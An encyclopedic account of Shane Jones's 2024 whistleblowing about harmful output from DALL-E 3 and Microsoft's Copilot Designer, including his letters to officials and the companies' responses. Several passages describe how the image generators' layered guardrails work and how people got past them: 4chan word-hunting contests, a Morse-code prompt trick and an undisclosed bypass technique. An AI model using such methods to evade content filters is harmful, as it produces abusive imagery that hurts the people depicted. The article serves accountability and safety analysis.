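# Shane Jones's January 2024 letter to Washington state's members of Congress and attorney general

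## What led Jones to write to public officials

On 30 January 2024 Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to four elected officials from Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters: Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and state attorney general Bob Ferguson. He told them that DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that makes pictures from written prompts, was a risk to public safety, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's close business partner, had tried to keep him from sharing his concerns publicly. The following month he met staff of the US Senate committee that handles much technology and consumer legislation.

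Before writing to the officials, Jones spent two months raising his concerns with his managers, through a Microsoft security reporting system and OpenAI's website, and in an open letter on LinkedIn. Most of what the public knows about those months comes from him. He gave some of the dates to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, on the day he wrote to the officials. That March, he retold the story in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter to Microsoft's board, and attached the January letter and the text of the LinkedIn post. Microsoft and OpenAI agree that he reported something but dispute its significance.

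Jones was a principal software engineering lead who had worked at Microsoft for six years, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI*. Testing image generators was not his assigned job. Microsoft has dedicated red teams, which try to make a product fail or misbehave so that the company can fix it, but it told TechTarget that Jones wasn't on any of them. Jones doesn't dispute this and calls the work his own "personal research".

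### DALL-E 3, Copilot Designer and their guardrails

OpenAI released DALL-E 3, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, in October 2023. OpenAI built it into ChatGPT and also offered it to software developers through an API, which lets other programs call the model. Microsoft put the model into Bing Image Creator, free for everyone, as it announced in *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*. On 23 January 2024, a week before Jones's letter, a notice in Microsoft's *How to create digital art with Designer (Bing Image Creator)* (2024) gave the product's new name as Designer. By March, Jones was calling it Copilot Designer.

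Guardrails are measures meant to stop such a generator from producing harmful pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document released with the model, describes them layer by layer, beginning with the training data. OpenAI filtered out the most explicit material, including graphic sex, graphic violence and some hate symbols. But it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery that it had used on the previous model, DALL-E 2, and relied more on narrow filters for particular categories. It did this to keep more images for training, and because the strict filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women.

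The other layers surround the finished model. ChatGPT may refuse a request for a picture. Classifiers (models trained to sort acceptable material from unacceptable) scan the user's messages, and blocklists catch particular words. ChatGPT then rewrites the request in greater detail and removes the names of public figures before passing it to DALL-E 3. Another classifier examines the finished picture and can block it. If the picture is sexually suggestive, the system can also run the prompt again, using the classifier to steer the drawing process away from whatever triggered it. OpenAI acknowledged that the checks on words were weak by themselves. Its testers had obtained forbidden content by describing it in innocent terms, which OpenAI gave as a reason for having several layers.

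Some of these layers belong to ChatGPT and not to DALL-E 3, so a product that reaches the model another way doesn't automatically get them. OpenAI noted that its own testers could see different results through ChatGPT and through the API. Microsoft supplied its own content moderation system, which it said removed harmful or inappropriate images, and an invisible watermark that identified each picture as AI-made. The difference seems to have mattered in practice. O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that Jones thought the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model but also said that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he was seeing in Copilot Designer.

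A bad picture from Copilot Designer could therefore come from a fault in OpenAI's model, in Microsoft's filters or in both, and it wasn't obvious whose job it was to find out which.

### The reports of December 2023

At the start of December, Jones found what he called a security vulnerability. He said it let him get past some of the guardrails and produce violent, disturbing images. Neither he nor the companies published how it worked, and both companies later said the technique did not bypass their safety filters.

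Jones says he told his leadership team about the problem on 1 December, and that they instructed him to also file it in "Report It Now", Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. He did, and received a reply the same day. According to the text Jones gave GeekWire, the person handling the case wrote that the team monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, that his report didn't seem to affect either, and that he might try OpenAI's website. The person ended the message with "I am proceeding with case closure."

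The reply is public only through Jones. If he quoted it fairly, it was a decision about which company was responsible for the problem, and nothing in it suggests that anyone tried the technique before closing the case. The decision had some logic, since the system handled intrusions and Jones was reporting what a model would draw. But Microsoft was then offering the public a product that ran on that model, so it had a stake in the problem whichever company was at fault. Microsoft has confirmed that it redirected Jones, telling GeekWire that it encouraged him to use OpenAI's reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product.

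Jones says he submitted the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December and heard nothing. OpenAI later said it investigated the report immediately on receiving it. Both could be true, since a company can investigate a report without replying to the sender. As Jones saw it, though, Microsoft had closed his case and OpenAI hadn't answered. Meanwhile, his own further testing had persuaded him that the problem went well beyond a single flaw.

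### The open letter and its deletion

On the morning of 14 December, five days after writing to OpenAI, Jones posted an open letter to its board on LinkedIn. He addressed it to the directors Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and to Microsoft, which had an observer's seat. He began by saying that the opinions were his own and not his employer's, then asked the board to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately, both in OpenAI's products and through the API.

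Jones wrote that the vulnerability was still open that morning, but by then he was more worried about the model behind the filters, which he thought could create "reprehensible images that reflect the worst of humanity". He feared for the mental health of children and of people affected by mass shootings, domestic violence or hate crimes. The post disclosed that the safeguards could be bypassed but did not explain how.

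Jones wanted OpenAI to review the whole process of building and releasing DALL-E 3, beginning with identifying and removing harmful content from the training data. He expected that the model would probably need retraining before OpenAI could safely release it again. He thought adding filters to a dangerous model after training was not enough, especially when nobody had tested them rigorously and when they "rely on AI to monitor AI". His reasoning appears to be that a model can produce harmful images because of what it learned in training, so a filter added afterwards hides that ability without removing it, and anyone who gets round the filter can still generate such images.

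OpenAI's own documentation supports a fair amount of Jones's criticism. The company had loosened its broad training filters and relied on later checks, many of which are AI models. His charge about testing is harder to support, at least for sexual content, because OpenAI published results for the classifier that screens finished pictures. During development, the share of sexually suggestive images it caught in material from an early trial rose from 73.5 to 93.9 percent. On a set of 64 hard cases, many with only a small offensive area, the share rose from 1.6 to 78.1 percent. The improved classifier still missed about a fifth of the hard cases, which is roughly the kind of gap Jones was worried about, although these figures cover sexual imagery and he was writing mainly about violence.

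His proposal also had a drawback that he didn't discuss. OpenAI had tried stricter broad filters on the earlier model, and they had made it less likely to depict women. A better filter might remove violent material without that side effect, so the drawback doesn't rule out his proposal. Still, OpenAI had partly cleaned the training data and then deliberately relaxed the filtering for reasons it had made public, and Jones's letter would have been stronger if he had answered them.

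Because Microsoft had a seat as observer, Jones promptly told his leadership team about the post. Shortly afterwards, he says, his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it. The department would email its specific justification very soon, but he was to take the post down immediately, without waiting for the email. Jones reluctantly complied. He says the email never came. Over the following month he repeatedly asked for the reason, and he offered to share information that could help fix the vulnerability and ideas for making image generators safer. When he wrote to the officials on 30 January, the legal department had still not contacted him directly.

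All of this rests on Jones's account. The order reached him through a manager he doesn't name, and he says he never received the email, the one document that would have settled the matter. In the statement GeekWire published, Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the order. There is still some reason to believe him, because he repeated the claim in writing to Microsoft's directors, who were in a good position to check it. The motive for the order is much less clear. The legal department may have wanted to spare a partner embarrassment, or it may have objected to an employee announcing an unfixed flaw in that partner's product. Without the promised explanation, there is no way to tell which.

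### The Taylor Swift images

Jones was still waiting for that explanation when sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X (formerly Twitter) on Wednesday 24 January 2024. NBC New York reported more than 27 million views in 19 hours, while Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cited The Verge's figure of more than 45 million views for a single post that stayed up for around 17 hours.

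The technology news site 404 Media soon connected the pictures to Microsoft. Its reporters Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole, quoted in Platformer, found that the images had been posted in a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women a day before they flooded X. At least one of the tools the group used was a free Microsoft image generator. 404 Media's follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, identified the tool as Designer and traced the images to the anonymous message board 4chan as well as to Telegram. The research firm Graphika later found that the images had started on 4chan in early January before moving to Telegram and then X, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024).

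This is good evidence that the people circulating the pictures used Microsoft's tool, but weaker evidence that the tool made these particular pictures. NBC New York called their origin unclear and pointed to a watermark from a website known for fake celebrity nudes. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, Microsoft said it had been unable to reproduce the images and had so far found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. Platformer stated flatly that Designer had created them. Jones was more careful in his letter to the officials, where he wrote "allegedly".

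The episode is only loosely connected to Jones's December warning, which was mostly about violent imagery, whereas the group made sexual images of a real person. No public evidence shows that the group used the technique he had reported. Jones called the episode "an example of the type of abuse I was concerned about", meaning people working around the guardrails of a product that ran on DALL-E 3. That claim is reasonable, and more modest than saying the group used the vulnerability he had found.

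Within days, on Friday 26 January, Microsoft said it was investigating whether anyone had misused its tool, as the Associated Press reported in NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*. In a statement that same week, which GeekWire later quoted, a spokesperson said the company had already "strengthened our existing safety systems". Thurrott describes the change as tighter filtering of prompt text, and 404 Media confirmed that the loopholes it had reported no longer worked. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*, the former recording-industry executive Neil Turkewitz objected that the new restrictions were aimed at fakes of celebrities and might leave less famous people exposed.

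SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on Microsoft's response on Monday 29 January. Jones sent his letter the next day, so it cannot have prompted the tightening that Microsoft had announced the week before. His December reports might in principle have contributed, but Microsoft presented the change as a response to the Swift images and maintained that his technique had never got past the filters.

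## The letter of 30 January 2024 and the companies' replies

Jones emailed all four officials the same two-page letter, with the text of his deleted LinkedIn post attached. GeekWire obtained a copy and published it that day, and by the evening Microsoft and OpenAI were answering questions about it. His LinkedIn post in December had criticized OpenAI and its model, but the letter, with the subject line "Microsoft's Knowledge of Risks Associated with AI Image Generation and DALL·E 3", also criticized his employer, Microsoft.

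### The four recipients

Jones seems to have picked the members of Congress because they represented him, not because of the committees they ran. He later called them "my representatives" in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, and he addressed Cantwell as a senator, without mentioning the committee she chaired.

Cantwell was nevertheless the best placed of the three. She chaired the Senate Commerce Committee throughout the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). According to the committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025), its business included the regulation of consumer products and services, communications, and technology policy. She could call a hearing, question the two companies or advance a bill, though she couldn't order a product off the market. The committee and its subcommittees also held only 51 hearings in those two years. Eleven were on nominations, and the rest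 had to cover subjects from aviation to fisheries.

Murray was president pro tempore of the Senate, a largely ceremonial office that she was the first woman to hold, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Vice Chair Murray*. Her practical power came from chairing that committee, which writes the bills that fund federal agencies. Any agency that Congress asked to collect reports about AI would need such funding. That month, however, she was busy trying to get the year's overdue spending bills through Congress, as the committee's *Murray Remarks on Next Steps in Passing Full-Year Appropriations Bills* (2024) shows. Smith, a Democrat in a House that Republicans controlled, could introduce legislation and press companies or agencies for answers, but he chaired no committee through which he could lead an inquiry.

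Ferguson was the only one of the four whose job was to enforce a law. The state's consumer protection statute, *Unfair Business Practices* (Washington State Legislature, 2023), bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade and lets the attorney general sue to stop them. Before suing, he can serve a company with a civil investigative demand, which requires it to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony. He needs only to believe that the company may have documents or information relevant to a possible violation.

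This power suited Jones's complaint because much of the evidence was inside Microsoft. An investigator could have asked for the company's tests of his technique and its record of the case it closed. The order to delete the LinkedIn post would have been harder to obtain. A civil investigative demand can't compel a company to hand over legally privileged material, and Microsoft could have argued that its lawyers' messages about the post were privileged.

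### What Jones claimed

The letter makes three claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. One is that DALL-E 3 was unsafe for public use. Jones said he had concluded this from "my understanding of how the model was trained" and from the vulnerabilities he had found. This was an informed outsider's judgement, since he worked for Microsoft and didn't say he had seen OpenAI's training data. He attached no pictures and gave no figures for how often the model produced harmful ones, so a congressional aide couldn't assess the danger from what he had sent.

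Jones also claimed that "Microsoft was aware of these vulnerabilities and the potential for abuse." Earlier in the letter, though, he describes finding and reporting only one vulnerability, and he never says what the others were or when Microsoft learned of them. Microsoft doesn't dispute that it had his December report, but it says the technique he reported didn't work, so by its account there was no vulnerability to know about.

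The remaining claim, that Microsoft tried to silence him, rests on the order to delete the LinkedIn post and the legal department's failure to explain it. Jones wrote that employees like him "should not be intimidated into staying silent". "Silence" is a strong word, since he didn't say that Microsoft had disciplined him, threatened his job or stopped him from raising the matter inside the company. But it is defensible, because an employee who gets an urgent, unexplained demand from the legal department can reasonably take it as a warning about what happens if he refuses.

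Jones didn't describe the vulnerability in the letter, which was sensible because he believed it was still open and the letter was in the press within hours. He also didn't accuse either company of breaking a particular law, and this omission probably weakened the letter more than the first, at least for Ferguson, the attorney general. To use the consumer protection statute, Ferguson would have needed an unfair or deceptive practice, such as Microsoft promising customers that the product was safe while knowing otherwise. Jones came close to this when he wrote that companies had a "responsibility to disclose known risks to the public". But he quoted no advertisement or safety promise, so Ferguson's staff would have had to build that case themselves.

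### What he asked for

Jones wanted the government to create a system "for reporting and tracking specific AI risks and issues" and to reassure employees of AI developers that they could raise concerns without retaliation. He also asked the four officials to look into the risks of DALL-E 3 and other image generators, and the corporate governance and "responsible AI practices" of the companies that build and market them.

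Jones directly asked the recipients only for the inquiry. He presented the reporting system and the protection for employees as steps he believed the government should take, and he acknowledged that legislation would take time. He told the officials he had concluded that DALL-E 3 should come off the market until OpenAI dealt with the risks, but he had made that demand of OpenAI and did not ask the officials to get it withdrawn.

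Jones's idea for a reporting system came fairly directly from his experience of taking one problem to two companies and getting a resolution from neither. A public body that logged each report and followed it to some outcome would at least have prevented that. He didn't say which agency should run the system, whether companies would have to take part, or whether its staff could test products themselves. The ability to test matters a lot, because without it the body would have had no way to decide between his report and the two companies' denials.

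His request about retaliation was even vaguer. Government reassurance does little to protect an employee whose employer can lawfully fire him. In practice, meeting the request would therefore have required a statute that specified which reports it covered and who could receive them, but Jones proposed no terms for one.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI replied

Microsoft told GeekWire that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that Jones use them so that it could test his concerns before he escalated them publicly. It said it had investigated his report and confirmed that his techniques didn't get past the filters in any of its image generators, and that it was contacting him about any remaining concerns.

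OpenAI said it had investigated the report immediately and that the technique "does not bypass our safety systems". The rest of its statement described the safeguards in ChatGPT and its own API. OpenAI said it had filtered the most explicit sexual and violent material out of the training data, and that it refused requests that named public figures, checked every picture before showing it to the user, and hired outside experts to look for weaknesses. It left questions about Microsoft's products to Microsoft.

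Both companies responded mainly to the December technique, the narrowest part of Jones's letter. His larger complaint was about the model itself, and OpenAI's remark about filtering the training data came closest to answering it. Neither company addressed the LinkedIn post. Microsoft sent a longer statement to the technology site Engadget, whose story appears in Gadgetblog's *Microsoft's legal department allegedly silenced an engineer who raised concerns*, but that statement didn't mention the order to delete the post either.

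Jones replied through GeekWire the same evening. "Microsoft's response is indicative of why I contacted my representatives," he said, and he argued again for an independent place to report problems. He said he *had* used the internal process, and he produced the message that closed his case on 1 December. He also said that nobody from Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns as of five o'clock that afternoon. He offered to help OpenAI fix the vulnerability, so he evidently still believed there was one.

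Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared on NBC's evening news that night in an interview recorded earlier. Asked about the fake pictures of Taylor Swift, he called the problem of deepfakes "alarming and terrible" and said "we have to act". He was talking about the wider problem, not about Jones, but his remarks contrasted awkwardly with the statement in which Microsoft found no fault in its filters.

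### Did the technique work?

Jones's claim and the companies' replies could both be true. He said he had got past "some of the guardrails", and the companies said he hadn't got past their safety filters or systems. A later check could have stopped whatever an earlier one missed.

OpenAI published a test that shows how this can happen. Its staff ran 500 requests from an early trial, all likely to produce pictures of public figures, through the finished system. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of them. The image generation component, which includes the check on finished pictures, refused another 29.0 percent. About 0.7 percent produced a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. When a request got past ChatGPT but failed at the next stage, the user could truthfully say that he had beaten a guardrail, and OpenAI could truthfully say that its system had worked. The test covered public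 figures rather than violence, but the layers work in much the same way for both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* explains that the company has kept the final check in later products.

This doesn't fully settle the matter, because Jones claimed more than bypassing an early check. He wrote in the LinkedIn post that anyone exploiting the vulnerability could "create disturbing, violent images". If he saw such images on his screen, the last filter had let them through.

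The accounts could conflict without anyone lying. The companies may have found Jones's pictures acceptable under their own content rules, in which case the filters had worked as designed and Jones thought the design was bad. The technique may also have worked only occasionally, because an image generator draws something different each time it runs and the classifiers that check the results miss some of what they should catch. Such a technique can fail in a short test, and neither company said how many times it had tried. They may also have tested a different product or setting from the one Jones used, although Microsoft's denial covered all of its image generators.

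A disagreement about what counts as harmful seems the most likely of these. Many of the examples Jones gave later were pictures that Microsoft's filters had allowed in response to ordinary requests. But this is a guess. To check it, an outsider would need the wording he used, the product and the date, the resulting pictures, and the companies' records of their own tests, none of which is public.

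Jones had a good reason to keep the details private while he thought the flaw was unfixed. The companies had a weaker reason. If the technique didn't work, publishing it and the test results would have done little harm and much to end the argument. Even a technique that fails at the last filter gives other people a head start, but the companies could still have shown the evidence to an independent tester.

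Other people were getting past the filters in January 2024, which makes Jones's claim that he had done so in December more plausible but does not confirm it. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reports Graphika's finding that 4chan users had spent weeks holding daily contests to find words that would get past the filters on Microsoft Designer and DALL-E. Microsoft had just closed the loopholes in Designer that 404 Media had reported.

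According to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI met Jones to discuss his concerns. It later thanked him publicly for a different discovery, that people could write a request in Morse code and get a picture the system would have refused in plain English. This suggests that he knew how to find ways past guardrails, which lends some support to his earlier claim but can't show that it was right.

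### Did he use the proper channels?

Jones has the stronger case on whether he gave Microsoft a chance to look into the problem before going public. Microsoft's first statement suggested that he had not, but it also said the company had investigated his report, so Microsoft must have received one. Jones says he told his leadership team 13 days before the LinkedIn post and two months before he wrote to the officials.

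Microsoft then added to its statement that, because the report "concerned an OpenAI product", it had encouraged Jones to use OpenAI's reporting channels, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI. This fits the message that closed his case. It also considerably weakens Microsoft's complaint that Jones had neglected its internal channels, because the people running one of those channels had sent him elsewhere on the day he used it.

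Microsoft's best defence is that Jones used the wrong reporting channel. The company told Engadget that its Office of Responsible AI, which oversees its AI policies, had set up an internal tool for employees to report concerns about AI models. "Report It Now" handled security incidents, so a complaint about harmful pictures arguably belonged with that office. But Jones says that his leadership team told him to use "Report It Now", and the person who closed the case suggested OpenAI's website rather than the Office of Responsible AI.

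In the longer statements in Gadgetblog, OpenAI also said that it had received the report on 1 December, whereas Jones says he submitted his own on 9 December. The simplest explanation is that the senior product leader at Microsoft forwarded it on the day Jones raised it. In that case, OpenAI may already have examined the technique and dismissed it before he filled in the form on its website, and Jones, unaware of this, took the lack of a reply as neglect and wrote to the board. A short message from either company might have prevented the open letter, or at least moved the argument to whether their tests were any good.

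### Jones as a whistleblower

When GeekWire asked, Jones said he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if he needed it. He described himself the same way to the Associated Press in March, as O'Brien reported.

Jones was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, since he reported what he believed was a danger while working for the company that sold the product. Legal protection, however, depends on what a person reports and to whom. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and Jones had written to the officials about a danger to the public without saying that anyone had broken a law. The reporting system and assurances he was asking for would have helped people in that position. AIWI knows of no legal support that he received, and he kept his job at Microsoft, so he apparently didn't have to rely on existing law to protect him.

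## The meetings with Senate staff and the letters of March 2024

In February 2024, within about a month of writing to the four officials, Jones met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired. He is the only public source for this and has given very little detail. O'Brien reported that Jones told the Associated Press on 6 March that he had met Senate staff the month before. The same day, in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones named the committee and told Microsoft's directors that he had given its staff "documents and materials". He offered the directors the same papers if they opened an investigation.

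Jones didn't say who attended, how many meetings there were, or whether the staff worked for the committee's Democrats or its Republicans. It is also unclear how the contact came about. Cantwell's office could easily have passed his letter to the committee she ran, but Jones may have approached the staff himself. The documents probably dealt at least partly with how Microsoft had treated him, because he offered them to the directors at the end of a passage about the deleted LinkedIn post and sent his collection of pictures separately.

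Some coverage described more senior contact than Jones claimed. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that he met members of the committee, which would mean senators, but he claimed only to have met staff. Committee aides meet many people, and these meetings don't commit the committee to anything, but if his account is right, Senate staff did listen to him.

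No public record shows that Murray, Cantwell, Smith or Ferguson replied to the January letter. GeekWire added responses from Microsoft, OpenAI and Jones to its story that day, but none from the four offices. In March CNN reported Jones's statement that he had raised his concerns with Ferguson, but did not mention a reply. The offices may have replied privately or passed the letter to someone else.

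Outsiders can't easily check what the congressional offices did, because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress. Nobody can use it to obtain the offices' correspondence with Jones or the documents he gave the committee. Washington's Public Records Act does cover the state attorney general, so anyone can ask Ferguson's office for the letter, any reply and any internal messages about it, although the office could withhold some material, such as legal advice. Such a request would be the simplest way to learn what at least one recipient did, but nobody seems to have published the results of one.

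### The internal post of 14 February

On 14 February Jones also raised the problem inside Microsoft again, posting a message headed "Copilot Designer Generating Harmful Content" in a community for senior leaders on the company's internal social network. He later said it received over 70,000 views. He wanted Microsoft to take Copilot Designer off the market while it fixed the product, and he repeated "we have to act" from Nadella's television interview.

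In December he had reported a way around the guardrails, which mattered mainly if someone set out to abuse the model. Now he was describing what the product drew for people who had no such intention. He wrote that the prompt "car accident", with nothing added, had produced an image of a woman kneeling in front of a car in her underwear, and several of women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking past. The prompt "pro choice" routinely gave him images he called "insensitive or outright alarming". AIWI describes pictures of demons and monsters in response to text about abortion rights.

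Some of his examples were less innocent. He complained that the product would draw endless pictures of children with realistic assault rifles if a user asked for teenagers playing assassins with them. The user gets roughly what he asked for, so the objection is that the filters should have refused. Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* gave a similar example, "teenagers 420 party", which uses slang for cannabis. That prompt produced pictures of underage drinking and drug use. Axios thought some of the results less dangerous than others, and noted that many such images were easy to find on social media and through search engines. The "car accident" pictures are much harder to dismiss this way because the prompt didn't ask for a half-dressed woman.

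The change strengthened his case. In January the companies had said that his technique didn't get past their filters, but that response didn't address a picture the product had generated from two ordinary words. The new examples were also safe to publish, unlike a working way around the guardrails, so other people could try them. CNBC, the business news channel that first reported the March letters, tried them and got similar images, according to AIWI.

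In the post, Jones said the Copilot Designer team faced "an uphill battle" because of how OpenAI had trained the model, and he acknowledged that the product did "a pretty good job" of catching blood and widespread gun violence. But he had already reported the pictures of armed children, and Microsoft still hadn't fixed the problem.

### The letters of 6 March

Three weeks later Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. CNN reported that he posted the FTC letter on LinkedIn, where he had deleted his open letter in December. There is no public sign that Microsoft asked him to take this one down.

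Jones asked the board committee responsible for environmental, social and public policy to commission three independent inquiries. One would examine whether Microsoft's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete the open letter. Under its charter, OpenAI's primary duty was "to humanity", and Jones argued that a commercial partner shouldn't keep a safety warning from the directors who owed that duty. He still didn't know whether Microsoft had passed the letter on to them. The conflict of interest he described was real, but any interference had a limited effect because GeekWire had published the text on 30 January.

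Another inquiry would look at why Microsoft's managers kept marketing products without telling consumers about their known risks. The last would review how the company handled reports about harmful AI, on which Jones had new evidence. Microsoft had said in January that its internal channels were "robust". Jones replied that the Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded to five employees. People who wrote to it got no tracking number and no promised response time, and as far as he could tell nobody monitored it around the clock. He added that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him the office didn't forward reports about the product to the people who ran it.

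If that is accurate, it damages Microsoft's best argument from January, that Jones had taken his first report to the wrong place. By March he had sent several reports to the office that was supposed to receive them and was still asking for the same fixes. But Microsoft did more than he acknowledged. It told TechTarget that it had arranged meetings for him with product leaders and responsible AI staff. It had also encouraged him to create an anonymous ID, which he agreed to share, so that the product team could trace his prompts and try to reproduce the results. Microsoft hasn't published what the team found.

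In his letter to Khan, Jones wrote that Microsoft marketed Copilot Designer as safe for everyone, "including children of any age", while knowing that it had systemic problems. Besides sexualized images, he listed political bias, underage drinking and drug use, misuse of trademarks and copyrights, conspiracy theories, and religion. After Microsoft refused to withdraw the product, he suggested that it at least add warnings and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", but he said it had done neither.

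These requests were much smaller than the suspension he had demanded in December or the inquiry he had sought in January. A warning label or a higher age rating would have left the model unchanged, but Microsoft could have introduced either one quickly and without OpenAI's help, and either would have given parents useful information.

Unlike his January letter, this one gave examples of how Microsoft presented the product to the public, citing the age rating and a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." The slogan is weak evidence that Microsoft presented the product as safe, since it reads more naturally as a claim about who can get it. The rating is stronger evidence, because a parent could reasonably take "E for Everyone" to mean that the app was suitable for a child. Jones asked the FTC to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers,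 and to work with companies on clearer disclosure, but he didn't ask it to investigate Microsoft for deceiving customers.

### What OpenAI had already disclosed

Jones quoted OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3 to show that the companies knew about the problem. In the quoted passage, OpenAI acknowledged that harmless prompts could occasionally lead the model to produce "suggestive or borderline racy content", particularly of women. Its examples included a person having a picnic and a woman named Sarah looking shocked. This is very close to what Jones reported, and it shows that he had neither imagined the tendency nor provoked it.

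But the passage describes "DALL·E-early", a version that OpenAI tested before release. According to the next part of the document, OpenAI added a method for steering the model away from such images, and on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them, the rate fell to 0.7 percent in the version it launched. Jones left this large reported improvement out of both March letters and the February post, though he did say that the problem persisted in Copilot Designer, which is the claim that matters.

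The 0.7 percent figure doesn't refute Jones either, because it comes from OpenAI's own test, and Microsoft's product may not have had all the same protections. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If he was right, users of Microsoft's product were getting pictures that OpenAI had already learned to prevent in its own.

That remark is in tension with his December open letter, in which he said that adding filters to a dangerous model wasn't enough. If ChatGPT's safeguards dealt with many of the problems, better safeguards could do a lot of good without any retraining. The two views are compatible if safeguards reduce the harm without removing its source. But the remark put more of the responsibility on Microsoft, which could have copied its partner's protections.

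The main gap in his evidence is how often the problem occurred. He gave the board an archive of more than 200 troubling images but didn't say how many pictures he had generated to get them. The archive would suggest a badly broken product if he had generated a thousand pictures, but a rare fault if he had generated a hundred thousand. The analyst Mark Beccue raised a related doubt in TechTarget, saying that the product had been available for some time and "nobody else is saying anything about seeing this issue". CNBC's results partly answer that objection. The Decoder also reported that the artist Josh McDuffie had been warning Microsoft for weeks about gory pictures of politicians, but he made those with prompts designed to get past the filters, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users saw.

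### What changed afterwards

The FTC confirmed on 6 March that it had received the letter. Its spokesman, Douglas Farrar, told Axios it had no comment, and there is no public record that it did anything further. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential, so its silence doesn't show whether it looked into the complaint.

Microsoft acted faster, and by 8 March, two days after CNBC's first report, Copilot Designer was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to a second CNBC report relayed by The Decoder. It also blocked requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. On 11 March Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, tried the three blocked phrases and got a message referring to Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines. Microsoft told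 CNBC only that it was continuously monitoring the product and adding controls.

Microsoft didn't credit Jones, but it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence. The prompts it blocked were among those in his complaints and CNBC's report. He had written about "pro choice" and the armed teenagers in a widely read internal post on 14 February, and had reported the teenagers earlier. Press coverage apparently led Microsoft to block these prompts within two days, after his reports had failed to do so for at least three weeks.

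The fix was also narrow. Blocking "pro choice" stops that phrase from producing a demon, but it doesn't change what the model associates with abortion, and it also stops people from using the phrase for harmless pictures. Jones had criticized more or less this approach in December. The Decoder reported that the product could still produce violent car crash scenes and pictures that appeared to infringe Disney's copyright, and Stuff found that questionable images were still easy to get.

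The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found that Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, and that there was no public information on whether the FTC or the board had met any of Jones's requests. Its undated case study mistakenly says that Jones raised the Taylor Swift images in his letter to the board. They appear in the January letter, which he attached to it. OpenAI moved on to newer image models, introducing one on 25 March 2025 and another in September 2026. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) calls the first "significantly more capable" than the DALL-E 3 series, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the second.

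Jones's relations with OpenAI seem to have improved. AIWI reports that he met with the company and said it valued independent researchers and had taken his feedback into account. AIWI gives no date for the meeting, so it may have come before or after the March letters. When AIWI wrote its account, he was still at Microsoft, as a principal software engineering manager, and still testing AI products in his spare time.

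## What lawmakers and the attorney general's office did later

Ferguson became governor of Washington in January 2025, and Nick Brown succeeded him as attorney general. That month Republicans took control of the Senate, so Cantwell and Murray lost their committee chairs. Cantwell became the ranking member, or top Democrat, on the Commerce Committee. Smith stayed in the House, where Democrats were still in the minority.

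Jones had asked the four recipients to investigate image generators and the companies behind them. He also wanted a public system for reporting AI risks and protection for employees who raise concerns. No public record shows that any of the four opened an inquiry, but Washington state set up a body to study AI, and Congress has since considered reporting rules and whistleblower protection. To judge whether the letter was connected to any of these measures, it helps to know whether the measure began before 30 January 2024, whether anyone involved credits Jones, and whether it does what he asked.

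### The AI Task Force

Senate Bill 5838, which created the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force, began too early to be a response to Jones. Its sponsors filed it on 12 December 2023, seven weeks before his letter and two days before his LinkedIn post, according to *Washington S 5838 (Artificial Intelligence Task Force)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Ferguson had requested the bill. In the announcement from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, he said the state must "protect against the potential for irresponsible use and unintentional consequences". A Senate committee held a hearing on the bill on 30 January, the day of Jones's letter, but this was a coincidence, since another committee had already approved the bill.

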